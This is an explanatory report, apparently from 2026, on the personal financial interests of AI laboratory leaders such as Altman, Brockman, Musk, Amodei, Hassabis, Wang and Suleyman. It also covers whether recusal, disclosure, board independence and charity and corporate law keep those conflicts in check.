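The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Altman gave Brockman a $10 million share of his own family office in 2017. The share was a form of pay, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no stock to give, while a talented engineer could earn millions in stock elsewhere. It may have been part of the equity that Altman testified he had given early employees.

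Musk had already objected to a similar idea. When Altman suggested in 2015 that OpenAI's staff could receive Y Combinator stock, Musk replied that combining it with a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives".

Musk learned about Brockman's share from Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office. Altman had mentioned it to Birchall in a separate conversation, and Birchall then emailed Musk that Altman had "compensated Greg on the side" and warned that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. The American Bazaar does not date the email, but Birchall described the effect on Brockman's loyalty as still to come, so he probably wrote it soon after the arrangement began.

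Brockman testified that he had not discussed his pay directly with Musk. When asked whether he was loyal to Altman, he said, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." Altman deserves some credit for telling Musk's adviser, which someone trying to hide the arrangement would hardly have done. But Musk was one of OpenAI's two chairmen and should not have had to learn about a senior colleague's pay by chance.

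The size of Brockman's share is unclear. An automated summary of his testimony, *OpenAI’s president does “all the things,” except answer a question*, puts it at 1%. If 1% was worth $10 million, the whole office was worth $1 billion in 2017. That seems high, because Bloomberg estimated Altman's Hydrazine funds at only $1.2 billion seven years later. The 1% or the $10 million may be wrong, or the $10 million may have included expected future gains.

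### How does this differ from owning part of a supplier?

Brockman's Helion shares gain value when Helion does well, so OpenAI can handle that conflict of interest by keeping him out of its decisions about Helion. His share of the family office gives him an interest in everything the office owns. If his share is f and the value of the office's holdings changes by ΔW, his wealth changes by:

f × ΔW

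Helion's June 2026 funding round added about $2.9 billion to the value of Altman's stake. If f is 1% and the office holds all of Altman's Helion shares, neither of which is certain, the round would have made Brockman about $29 million richer, in addition to any gain on his own Helion shares. He would also have gained from Reddit, Stripe and any other holdings in the office, including some he might never have heard of. OpenAI therefore needs a full list of Altman's investments to identify all of Brockman's conflicts.

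The arrangement also makes Altman's recusals less effective. When he steps aside from a decision about one of his companies, Brockman, as OpenAI's president, is an obvious person to take over, but he may gain from the same deal. There is no public record of who made OpenAI's final decisions about Helion. If Brockman helped make them, Altman's recusal removed the person with the largest stake but left someone with a financial interest in the same outcome.

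A share in a colleague's investments also creates a personal tie. Altman decides what the office buys and sells, so Brockman has a reason to want Altman to keep his money, reputation and access to good deals. Brockman might also feel grateful for a $10 million gift. CoreWeave shares create no such tie and would be worth the same if the two men fell out.

The tie mattered most in 2017, when OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company and who would control it. Brockman wrote in his journal about a chance to "get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the leader he would choose. (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) dates the entry to 2017, which fits the events better than Sherwood News's date of August 2018, when Musk had already left the board.) Brockman had no OpenAI shares yet, so $10 million from one of the two rivals could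 have mattered a lot to him.

Some evidence suggests that the share did not decide the matter. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk and Altman an email objecting to the amount of control Musk wanted. They also asked in the email why Altman cared so much about being chief executive and said they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. If Altman had already given Brockman the share by then, it did not stop Brockman from challenging him. People with no financial tie to Altman could also have had good reasons not to want Musk in sole control.

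Brockman showed much stronger loyalty in November 2023, when he resigned within hours of the board dismissing Altman. But by then he had been Altman's close colleague for eight years and owned OpenAI shares that the crisis might have made worthless. Most of OpenAI's employees also threatened to leave, though they owned no part of Altman's family office.

### Does a small stake matter to someone with $30 billion?

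Brockman has a good reason not to let OpenAI overpay a supplier, because he owns 3.5% of OpenAI. He would gain from an overpayment only if he owned more than 3.5% of the supplier. A 3.5% stake in Helion would be worth about $545 million at its June valuation of $15.5 billion, and no public information suggests that he owns that much.

This protection is weaker when a deal helps the supplier without costing OpenAI anything. If Brockman owned 1% of Helion (an invented figure), a $1 billion increase in Helion's valuation would make him $10 million richer. An agreement that gave OpenAI a free option to buy electricity could contribute to such an increase, and his OpenAI shares would give him no reason to oppose it.

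A small stake can also decide a close choice. Suppose two suppliers offer OpenAI almost the same terms, and picking the slightly worse one costs OpenAI $10 million. Brockman would lose only $350,000 through his OpenAI shares, which he could easily make back if he owned part of the worse supplier and its shares rose on the news. That sum is tiny beside his fortune, so it might not tempt him, but it also gives him little financial reason to look hard for the better offer.

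Brockman's outside stakes add little to his financial interest in faster AI progress. If faster progress raised OpenAI's value by 10%, he would gain about $3 billion, so he would keep his main financial interest in a fast buildout even if he sold all his shares in suppliers. Altman, by contrast, would lose most of his known financial interest in the buildout if he sold his outside holdings.

### Musk's departure from OpenAI

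OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Musk was leaving its board. Tesla, the car company he runs, was becoming more focused on AI, and OpenAI said his departure would eliminate a potential future conflict. The conflict arguably already existed, because Tesla had hired the researcher Andrej Karpathy away from OpenAI eight months earlier. Altman gave a similar reason for leaving Helion's board in 2026.

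The announcement left out the fight over control. OpenAI later published emails and a timeline of the dispute. It says its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and that Musk wanted majority ownership and control of the for-profit company they discussed creating. OpenAI had an interest in making Musk look bad because he was suing it at the time, but Brockman's private journal also describes a choice about whether to let Musk take charge.

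### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk became chief executive of his own AI laboratory, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed a public call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He was also running Tesla, which was building AI for self-driving cars and robots, so he had to decide which company would get his best ideas, engineers and chips.

Some Tesla shareholders thought Musk was favouring xAI. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he would prefer to build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes. That June, CNBC reported that he had told Nvidia to send thousands of chips reserved for Tesla to X and xAI first. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to install them, so they would have sat in a warehouse. The same month, Tesla shareholders, including a Cleveland pension fund for bakers and Teamsters, sued him and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They argued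 that xAI was a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla.

xAI then changed hands through two mergers. It acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June 2026 share offering, the company treats both mergers as deals between entities under common control. Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

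SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in stock, and the combined company was reportedly worth about $1.25 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI co-founder under fire in court over $30bn stake* (2026). In an all-stock deal, a higher price for xAI gives its shareholders a larger part of SpaceX and leaves existing SpaceX shareholders with less. Someone who controls both companies could set the price to favor whichever one he owns more of.

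The merger also gave xAI access to SpaceX's money. AI accounted for $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion that SpaceX spent on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. The AI business had lost $6.4 billion the year before. People who invested in rockets and satellite internet now own part of an AI laboratory, and their returns depend heavily on whether the AI spending turns a profit.

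Musk can gain through SpaceX when a competitor to xAI grows. Semafor reported that Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with xAI's, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, or $15 billion a year.

### Tesla's investment and batteries

Tesla's shareholders voted in November 2025 on a non-binding proposal that the company invest in xAI. Holders of about 1.06 billion shares voted in favour, holders of 916 million voted against, and holders of 473 million abstained. Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against, so the proposal failed with about 43% support. The board made no recommendation.

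Two months later, Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI. It could do so legally because the vote was only advisory, and it said it had invested on the same market terms as the other investors in the round. This is a reasonable defence of the price, but it doesn't address the objection of shareholders who thought Tesla should not fund its chief executive's other company at all.

Tesla bought preferred stock. *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (Phillips, 2026) reports that this stock was converted into SpaceX shares. Tesla received 18,990,195 of them, about 0.15% of the company. At SpaceX's planned offering price of $135 a share, they were worth $2.56 billion, a paper gain of 28%. Tesla's shareholders therefore seem to have done well so far, although few of them could have known that SpaceX was about to buy xAI.

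xAI also pays Tesla, mainly for Megapacks, large batteries that store electricity for xAI's data centres. The table shows the main dealings that SpaceX disclosed, along with Tesla's investment.

| Dealing | Amount |
|---|---|
| xAI's purchases from Tesla, 2024 | $191 million |
| xAI's purchases from Tesla, 2025 | $506 million |
| xAI's purchases from Tesla, January–April 2026 | $303 million |
| SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla, 2025 | $147 million |
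| Tesla's investment in xAI, 2026 | $2 billion |
| xAI's equipment leases from Valor, total payments | $20.2 billion |

xAI's purchases add up to exactly $1 billion, and $269 million of that was for Megapacks in April 2026 alone. SpaceX's own purchases in 2025 included about $131 million of Cybertrucks, Tesla's pickup trucks, at suggested retail prices, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026).

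SpaceX states that its own agreements with Tesla are on terms at least as good for SpaceX as an unrelated buyer would get. Its description of xAI's purchases includes no such assurance. SpaceX may have less to say about those agreements because xAI signed them before SpaceX owned it, so the omission does not show that xAI paid a bad price. Comparing xAI's price per Megapack with what Tesla charged other large customers would help settle whether it did.

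The two companies are also planning a chip factory called Terafab and an AI software project called Macrohard. Electrek (2026) noted that the companies had not agreed on financial terms or on who would own the intellectual property. The Star's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links* (2026) reports that Tesla is also building a solar factory, partly to supply the data centres that SpaceX wants to put in orbit.

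### Which company does Musk gain from favouring?

Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025. His share of SpaceX is roughly 40%, leaving out stock options and 1.3 billion restricted shares that he can vote but has not yet earned. (He will get a billion shares if SpaceX puts a million-person colony on Mars, Semafor reported.)

If xAI overpaid Tesla by $100 million for batteries, Musk would gain about $20 million through Tesla and lose about $40 million through SpaceX. He would do better if xAI underpaid, so Tesla's other shareholders have the most reason to check the battery prices. They had the same reason to check the price Tesla paid for its xAI shares, because overpaying would also have moved money from a company in which Musk owns a fifth to one in which he now owns about two-fifths.

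These sums are trivial for Musk, whose SpaceX shares were worth more than $600 billion at the planned offering price. Which company gets the AI business matters far more. If that business is worth $100 billion, his share would be worth about $40 billion inside SpaceX but about $20 billion inside Tesla. This difference fits the complaint in the Delaware lawsuit, though it does not prove that money was his motive. He said openly that he wanted more control than Tesla gave him, and he has that at SpaceX.

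### The leases from Valor

xAI's largest related-party deals are with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm run by Antonio Gracias, who has been a SpaceX director since 2010. An xAI subsidiary sold chips to Valor and leased them back for use in its data centres. The three leases require total payments of about $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them.

A lease like this can keep debt off a company's balance sheet. But according to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that xAI had kept control of the chips and that the deals were loans. SpaceX therefore had to record $9 billion of debt to the firm of one of its directors.

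Gracias and Valor's funds also hold about 4% of SpaceX, worth roughly $68 billion at the offering price, so his firm would lose far more from serious damage to SpaceX than it could gain by overcharging on the leases. Still, a director whose firm is owed billions may find it hard to judge whether the laboratory should borrow less or build more slowly. Gracias could also be expected to sit on the committee that oversees Musk's pay.

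### Are Musk's open holdings less worrying than Altman's private ones?

Far more is known about Musk's interests. SpaceX had to disclose every related-party transaction above $120,000, including the $1 million it spent on tunnels from Musk's Boring Company and the $4 million it spent on his security firm in 2025. By contrast, the price of OpenAI's deal with Reddit stayed private for two years. Musk has been more open largely because the law required it. Before xAI joined SpaceX, outsiders learned about xAI's dealings with Tesla mostly because Tesla is a public company.

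Musk also faces much weaker checks. OpenAI was able to refuse Altman when he wanted it to invest in Helion. Musk was due to hold more than 80% of SpaceX's votes after the offering, and only holders of a special class of shares, nearly all of which he owns, can remove him as chief executive. SpaceX's charter also lets him compete with the company and take business opportunities for himself. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) points out that investors may trust Musk to make a company more valuable without trusting him to divide that value fairly.

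SpaceX planned to have its audit committee review related-party transactions after the offering, and any member with an interest in a deal would not take part in reviewing it. That would be an improvement, but Musk can elect most of the board. Ira Ehrenpreis, one of the directors SpaceX considers independent, also sits on Tesla's board, so he owes loyalty to both companies in any deal between them. A shareholder who wanted to sue on SpaceX's behalf would need 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion.

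Musk can reasonably answer that, because he owns about 40% of SpaceX, he would bear a large part of the loss from any deal that damaged the company, whereas Altman would lose almost nothing if OpenAI's value fell. Investors can also read about Musk's conflicts of interest before they buy, and pay less for the shares if they are worried.

Neither point helps much if the concern is AI safety. Musk's large stake makes him careful with SpaceX's money, but it also gives him more to lose from a slowdown. If a long slowdown cut SpaceX's value by 10%, he would lose about $64 billion, at least twelve times the value of Altman's entire Helion stake. And a lower stock price doesn't protect people who own no SpaceX shares from a dangerous AI system.

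## What is known about the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft?

Anthropic's founders, like Musk, have most of their known wealth in the laboratory they run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. It had to publish a prospectus first, so more is known about its founders' finances than about the finances of the AI leaders at Google, Meta or Microsoft.

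### Anthropic's founders

Seven of the people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic own almost identical stakes. Each has about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, worked out from the prospectus. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had 240.6 million at the end of September. They were worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, and about $29 billion on 4 December, when Fortune put the share price roughly 45% higher. (The founders registered to sell some shares in the offering, but the October version of the filing left the numbers blank, so he may now have fewer.)

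Amodei's pay is small compared with his stake in Anthropic. He received $18 million for 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says* (Dina, 2026). The total includes $2.7 million for personal security and a salary of $654,167, about ten times what OpenAI paid Altman in 2024. If Anthropic's share price moves by 0.1%, the value of Amodei's stake changes by at least $20 million, more than his pay for the whole year.

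The prospectus is much less informative about what the founders own elsewhere, because its ownership table lists only Anthropic shares. Anthropic would have to disclose a large deal with a company that a founder controlled. But SEC rules generally exempt a deal if the insider's only interest in it is a stake of less than 10% in the other company. The prospectus could therefore omit a founder's 5% stake in a power startup that sells to Anthropic.

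No Anthropic founder is publicly known to have an outside stake comparable to Altman's in Helion. This is weak evidence that none exists, since reporters have had good reason to look for one. The table omits Benjamin Mann, who was there at the start and is often called a co-founder, so the size of his Anthropic stake is unknown.

Anthropic's largest known suppliers are public companies that also finance it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. Google and Amazon also supply Anthropic with computing power and invest in it. Anthropic blacked out some of the prices in these contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether it got a good deal.

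Even if a founder owned shares in one of these suppliers, a single contract would hardly affect the founder's wealth. A founder with $100 million of stock in a supplier worth $1 trillion would own 0.01% of it. If Anthropic overpaid that supplier by $100 million, the founder's share would be $10,000. If the AI buildout sped up and the supplier's stock rose by 10%, the founder would gain $10 million.

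A small private supplier would be more worrying. A founder who owns 1.4% of Anthropic would gain if Anthropic overpaid a supplier in which he held more than 1.4%. For the same to be true of Brockman, he would have to own more than 3.5% of the supplier, and Musk, at SpaceX, about 40%.

### The pledge to give away 80%

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropic causes. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, arguing that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The promised shares were worth $112 billion at the offering price. But the prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and the founders have not decided who will get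 the money or when.

There are some signs that they mean it. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls discussing philanthropy with Amodei on a car journey when both were doctoral students, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). This was long before either had Anthropic shares, though the story is Kaplan's own account.

Better evidence is that Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors give up the money for good but can still recommend where it goes. The shares were worth about $380 million at the offering price and equal about 2% of the stake he still has. He may have made other gifts that the ownership table doesn't show. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, so a slow start to the giving would not be a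 sign of bad faith.

The pledge may make Amodei less interested in fast progress, but that depends on how much he cares about the money he has promised to give away. If a long slowdown cut Anthropic's value by a third, he would lose about $6.7 billion at the offering price. If he thinks of the promised 80% as already gone, his own loss would be only $1.3 billion, close to the $1.4 billion or more that Altman would lose if Helion's value fell by the same fraction. But he may still care about the other $5.3 billion, because a donor who believes in a cause may want the money as badly as someone who would spend it on himself, and may find it easier to justify taking risks to get it.

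Anthropic's own charitable fund, the Public Benefit Fund, is similarly tied to the company's growth. The company gave it 846.8 million shares, or 5% of its stock. Each time Anthropic's value rises by half from a set starting point, the board can give the fund a further 2%. Canelakes put the first such increase at about $124.50 a share, slightly above the early December price. The founders don't own the fund, but anyone who wants it to do a lot of good has another reason to hope for a higher valuation.

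The pledge covers Anthropic shares but not other investments, so it would also make outside holdings a larger part of what a founder has left. After giving away 80%, each founder would own about 0.3% of Anthropic. A founder who owned a larger percentage of a supplier would then gain if Anthropic overpaid it. This worry is theoretical unless a founder has such a stake, but it is a good reason to ask the founders for a list of their outside investments.

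Giving away the money need not reduce the founders' influence. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own together has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. Amodei can also vote the shares in the two charity funds, and Dina reports that this includes shares other people give to the funds. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can appoint most of the board.

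### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and sold it to Google in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. In 2023 Google combined its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind and put him in charge. It is unclear how much he made from the sale or how many shares he has in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet must publish the shareholdings of its directors and a few top executives, but the head of a laboratory is not necessarily one of them.

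Hassabis also founded Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, in 2021 and became its chief executive. Isomorphic is an Alphabet company, so it may not count as an outside interest. But it has other shareholders too, because it raised $600 million in March 2025 in a round led by Thrive Capital, which later led Helion's round. If DeepMind lent Isomorphic researchers or models too cheaply, those other shareholders would gain at Alphabet's expense.

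Hassabis would gain too if he had Isomorphic shares or options, but no figure for either is public. Even without them, he would owe loyalty to both sides of any deal between the two organisations, much as Altman does with Merge Labs. Isomorphic depends less on the AI buildout than Helion does, because its drugs still have to work in patients even if better models help find them.

Other senior researchers at Google have invested in startups. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was reportedly an early backer of Perplexity, an AI search engine that competes with Google. Yann LeCun reportedly invested as well, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Dean's conflict of interest differs from Altman's because Dean would profit if a competitor took customers from his employer. His stake is probably worth much less than his Alphabet shares, since he joined Google in 1999, although neither amount is public.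 Such investments are common in Silicon Valley, where startup founders are often former colleagues of their backers.

### Meta

In 2025 Meta recruited several people who already had large interests in other AI companies, and it bought into some of those companies while hiring them. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to become Meta's chief AI officer. Scale distributed much of the money to its shareholders, including Wang, who also kept shares and a board seat.

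Wang therefore had a stake in one of Meta's suppliers when he started. If he owned 10% of Scale (an invented figure) and Meta overpaid it by $100 million, he would gain up to $10 million. Meta would recover up to $49 million through its own shares in Scale, which would reduce its loss but not Wang's gain. Within months, however, Meta's researchers were reportedly also buying data from Scale's competitors, which suggests that Wang was not steering all of Meta's work to his old company.

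Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross joined Meta with interests in their venture fund, NFDG, which invested in AI startups. Friedman had run the software site GitHub, and Gross had co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a competing laboratory, with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Meta reportedly arranged to buy part of the outside investors' interests in NFDG, but the two men's own interests could still create conflicts whenever Meta dealt with a company in the fund's portfolio.

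One possible conflict concerns CoreWeave, the cloud computing company in which Brockman owns shares. Friedman and Gross took part in a CoreWeave funding round in 2023. In September 2025, a few months after hiring them, Meta signed a contract to buy up to $14.2 billion of computing power from CoreWeave. In January 2026, Meta put Gross in charge of a group whose work included partnerships with suppliers. There is no evidence that either man influenced the contract. CoreWeave went public in March 2025, so they may have sold their shares before Meta signed it, but no document comparable to the list of Altman's stakes shows what they kept.

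Most of Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is in Meta, which he founded. He owns about 13% of the company, so he would bear a substantial part of the cost if it overpaid for data or computing power. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Like Anthropic's founders, he has kept control of the votes.

### Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and later started another AI company, Inflection. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him to run its consumer AI business. It also hired most of Inflection's staff and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use its models. Microsoft was already an investor in Inflection, and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, had co-founded Inflection.

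It is unclear how much Suleyman received or whether he still owns part of Inflection. He was also a partner at the venture firm Greylock and may have an interest in some of its investments. No public document lists his personal holdings.

Hiring deals like Suleyman's and Wang's involve a conflict of interest that arises before the executive starts work. Both men were on the selling side and could legitimately want a high price, so someone else at Microsoft or Meta had to judge whether the price was fair. Once they were in the job, any financial conflict depended on how much of their stake in the old company they had kept. An executive who had sold everything for cash would have no financial reason to favour his old company, though he might still feel loyal to it.

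Any Microsoft shares Suleyman owns also give him indirect exposure to OpenAI, because Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring. Google's investment in Anthropic similarly gives Alphabet's shareholders an interest in one of DeepMind's main competitors. The head of a laboratory inside a large technology company may therefore gain a little when a competitor does well.

### How do the patterns compare?

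| Leader | Where the known wealth lies | Likely effect of an AI slowdown | Deals that need most scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Anthropic shares | Very large loss | Any with a small private supplier they part-own |
| Altman | Stakes in suppliers and startups | Large loss, mainly through Helion | Those with companies he part-owns |
| Hassabis | Probably Alphabet shares | Smaller loss, since Alphabet has other businesses | Those between DeepMind and Isomorphic |
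| Wang | Scale AI, including past payouts | Unclear, since much of it may now be cash | Meta's purchases from Scale |
| Friedman and Gross | Probably their fund and Meta stock | Probably a loss spread over many startups | Those with companies in the fund |
| Suleyman | Unknown | Unknown | Any with Inflection |

Wealth in the employer's shares is the most reassuring pattern in the table for someone worried about self-dealing. Amodei would lose money if Anthropic wasted it, while Altman would lose almost nothing if OpenAI did. But Amodei's position looks worse than Altman's to someone worried about a race to build dangerous AI. At least before the pledge, he has several times as much money that depends on how fast AI advances. Most of it also depends on a single laboratory staying among the leaders, so selling any outside investments he may have would barely change his position.

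A fund is harder to judge than either, because its managers may own small parts of dozens of companies. Each stake may be too small to affect a decision, but together they could give the managers a strong interest in the growth of AI startups generally. Recusal also becomes impractical if the portfolio includes half of the laboratory's potential suppliers. Meta would need to know what the fund holds and how much of the profit goes to Friedman and Gross.

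These comparisons may partly reflect who has been sued. Musk's lawyers could demand documents from OpenAI and question its leaders under oath, but no comparable trial has examined the personal investments of Amodei, Hassabis, Wang or Suleyman. They could have similar holdings that are not in the public record. Altman may well have more outside interests than the others, since few people run a leading laboratory after backing several hundred startups, but the evidence can't show how many more.

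Brockman's case suggests that a lack of public information about an executive's outside investments can be misleading. Like Anthropic's founders now, he had a huge stake in his own laboratory and was not known as a big startup investor. His stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and in Altman's family office came to light when lawyers questioned him.

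## Do recusal, disclosure and outside scrutiny control these conflicts?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 partly because they knew so little about his investments and whether they conflicted with his job, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the House Oversight Committee later quoted. Without disclosures about his startup holdings, they couldn't work out how he might profit from deals he pursued for OpenAI. They almost certainly knew something about his outside interests, since he had vouched for Helion to the board a year earlier while he was Helion's chairman. But he had also invested in several hundred other companies.

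In public, the directors said only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. He returned five days later, and a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024, OpenAI summarised the findings, blaming the dismissal on a breakdown of trust and ruling out product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances as causes. The summary doesn't mention Altman's investments, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the *Journal*'s account. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that no written report came out.

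The new board said at the same time that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy, setting up a whistleblower hotline and creating more committees. Reuters reported that the board gave few details (Tong and Tiwary, 2024). Bret Taylor, the chairman, said that year that an audit committee reviews executives' conflicts, but the announcement didn't mention one.

OpenAI had still not published the policy's details in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups that monitors the company's restructuring. The campaign also found no public confirmation of who sits on the audit committee. Outsiders can't check whether Altman has followed the policy, because they don't know what it requires of him.

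### Which steps does recusal cover?

Altman told the court that his recusal from OpenAI's dealings with Helion covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms. A deal has several other stages, and an executive can influence all of them.

| Stage | What a conflicted executive could do | Covered by Altman's description? |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the company needs | Set targets that suit the supplier | No |
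| Proposing a deal | Choose which supplier the company considers | No |
| Vouching for it | Reassure directors about the technology or founders | No |
| Negotiating | Concede on price or conditions | No |
| Deciding to proceed | Vote or give the order | Yes |
| Approving the final terms | Vote or sign | Yes |
| Supervising performance | Excuse delays, renew or expand the contract | No |

Whoever proposes a deal has a lot of power, because a board usually judges whether the deal in front of it is acceptable, not whether it is the best available. Suppose ten suppliers would be acceptable, and the chief executive owns part of the seventh best. If he brings only that one to the board, independent directors may approve it in good faith without seeing the six better offers, even if he recuses himself from the vote.

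Vouching is harder to judge, since an executive who has invested in a startup may know more about it than anyone else at his company. But the directors can't easily tell his knowledge from his hopes. And as with Reddit, negotiators may largely settle the terms before the board sees them.

The last stage gets the least attention. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, for example, runs for years, and someone has to decide how to respond if a delivery is late and whether to buy more. These decisions often don't need a board vote, and when they don't, a recusal limited to votes doesn't cover them.

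When an executive recuses himself, his employees can still know what he wants. They can read about his stake in the news, and he influences their pay and promotion. They may stand out if they block his favourite project, whereas they would share the blame for approving a bad deal with many others. OpenAI's staff raised doubts about investing in Helion, and the company declined, so employees can resist this pressure. The pressure would be weaker if an outside expert assessed such deals and reported directly to the audit committee.

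US law has a broader rule for federal officials, who may not take part in a contract in which they have a financial interest, including through "decision, approval, disapproval, recommendation, the rendering of advice". If OpenAI had a similar rule, Altman could not have vouched for Helion or proposed that OpenAI invest in it. But the federal rule applies only to particular matters, such as a contract or a lawsuit, and generally not to broad policy, such as how fast to build data centres.

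### Are the directors who decide instead independent?

When Altman recuses himself, the decision passes to colleagues and directors who may have conflicts too. Brockman owns shares in several of the same suppliers as Altman. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the restructuring, the director Adam D'Angelo also had a personal stake in Cerebras.

Four directors run companies that buy from OpenAI. Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer through its Poe app. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Not For Private Gain counts six of the nine directors of OpenAI's for-profit company as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six are these four, Altman, and Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment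 firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund.

A customer's conflict is usually the opposite of a supplier's. Taylor would benefit if OpenAI charged Sierra too little. A director whose company depends on OpenAI's models may also be reluctant to fall out with OpenAI's chief executive. This worry is stronger for Sierra and Quora than for BNY, a large bank that could probably switch to another model fairly easily.

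OpenAI has promised California and Delaware that most of these nine directors will be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. If it treated all six directors with commercial ties as conflicted, only three would count as independent, two short of a majority.

A stock market listing might not make the standard much stricter. Under Nasdaq's general test, for instance, a customer's executive does not count as an independent director if the customer's payments exceed 5% of the listed company's revenue in a year. A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $30 billion could therefore treat a customer's chief executive as independent while the customer paid it $1.5 billion a year.

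### What does the law require?

Because a charity controls OpenAI, its insiders face some limits that most executives do not. A US charity may not hand its money to insiders, and if it overpays one, the insider must return the excess and pay a 25% tax on it. For example, if a charity pays its president $12 million for a building worth $10 million, the president owes the charity $2 million and the government $500,000. If he doesn't repay the charity in time, he owes a further tax of 200% of the excess, or $4 million.

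It is unclear how far these rules apply to OpenAI's contracts. The for-profit company signs the contracts, and the charity owns only about a quarter of that company, although it appoints the board. The rules also automatically cover payments to a company only if the charity's insiders together hold more than 35% of that company's votes. Altman's Helion stake, at around 30%, might fall just short unless Brockman's shares bring the total above 35%. A payment to a company below the threshold could still be covered if it was a way of passing money to an insider.

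Company law in Delaware, where OpenAI's for-profit company is registered, offers another check. A deal in which a director has an interest gains some legal protection if disinterested directors approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts. Since a 2025 amendment, those facts include the director's part in starting and negotiating the deal. This gives Altman a reason to tell the board about the early stages of a deal, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

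The most specific obligations come from OpenAI's restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before agreeing in October 2025 not to oppose it. OpenAI must have robust conflict-of-interest policies. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations, which excludes Altman. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorneys general's staff at least quarterly, so the two states can ask about deals that the public can't see.

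The agreements are stricter on safety and security matters, where directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits "or any other interest". Taken literally, this bars Altman from considering his outside holdings when he acts as a director on these matters. The rule can't prevent a bias he doesn't notice, but a separate safety committee can also delay a model. Zico Kolter, its chair, testified that it had formally done so twice. Kolter sits only on the charity's board, as does Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

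Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the mission takes less priority in other decisions, such as lobbying, than in safety decisions. An executive's stake in the buildout may matter most in these other decisions, because he can argue for cheaper power or looser rules on data centres without making a safety decision.

Two campaigners, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), report in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the state's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI when they requested public records. They don't describe its scope, so it may or may not cover Altman's investments.

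### What would a prospectus reveal?

SEC rules require a company to disclose a deal worth more than $120,000 if an executive, director or large owner has a material interest in it. The company must also describe how it reviews such deals, so a prospectus could reveal how OpenAI's policy works.

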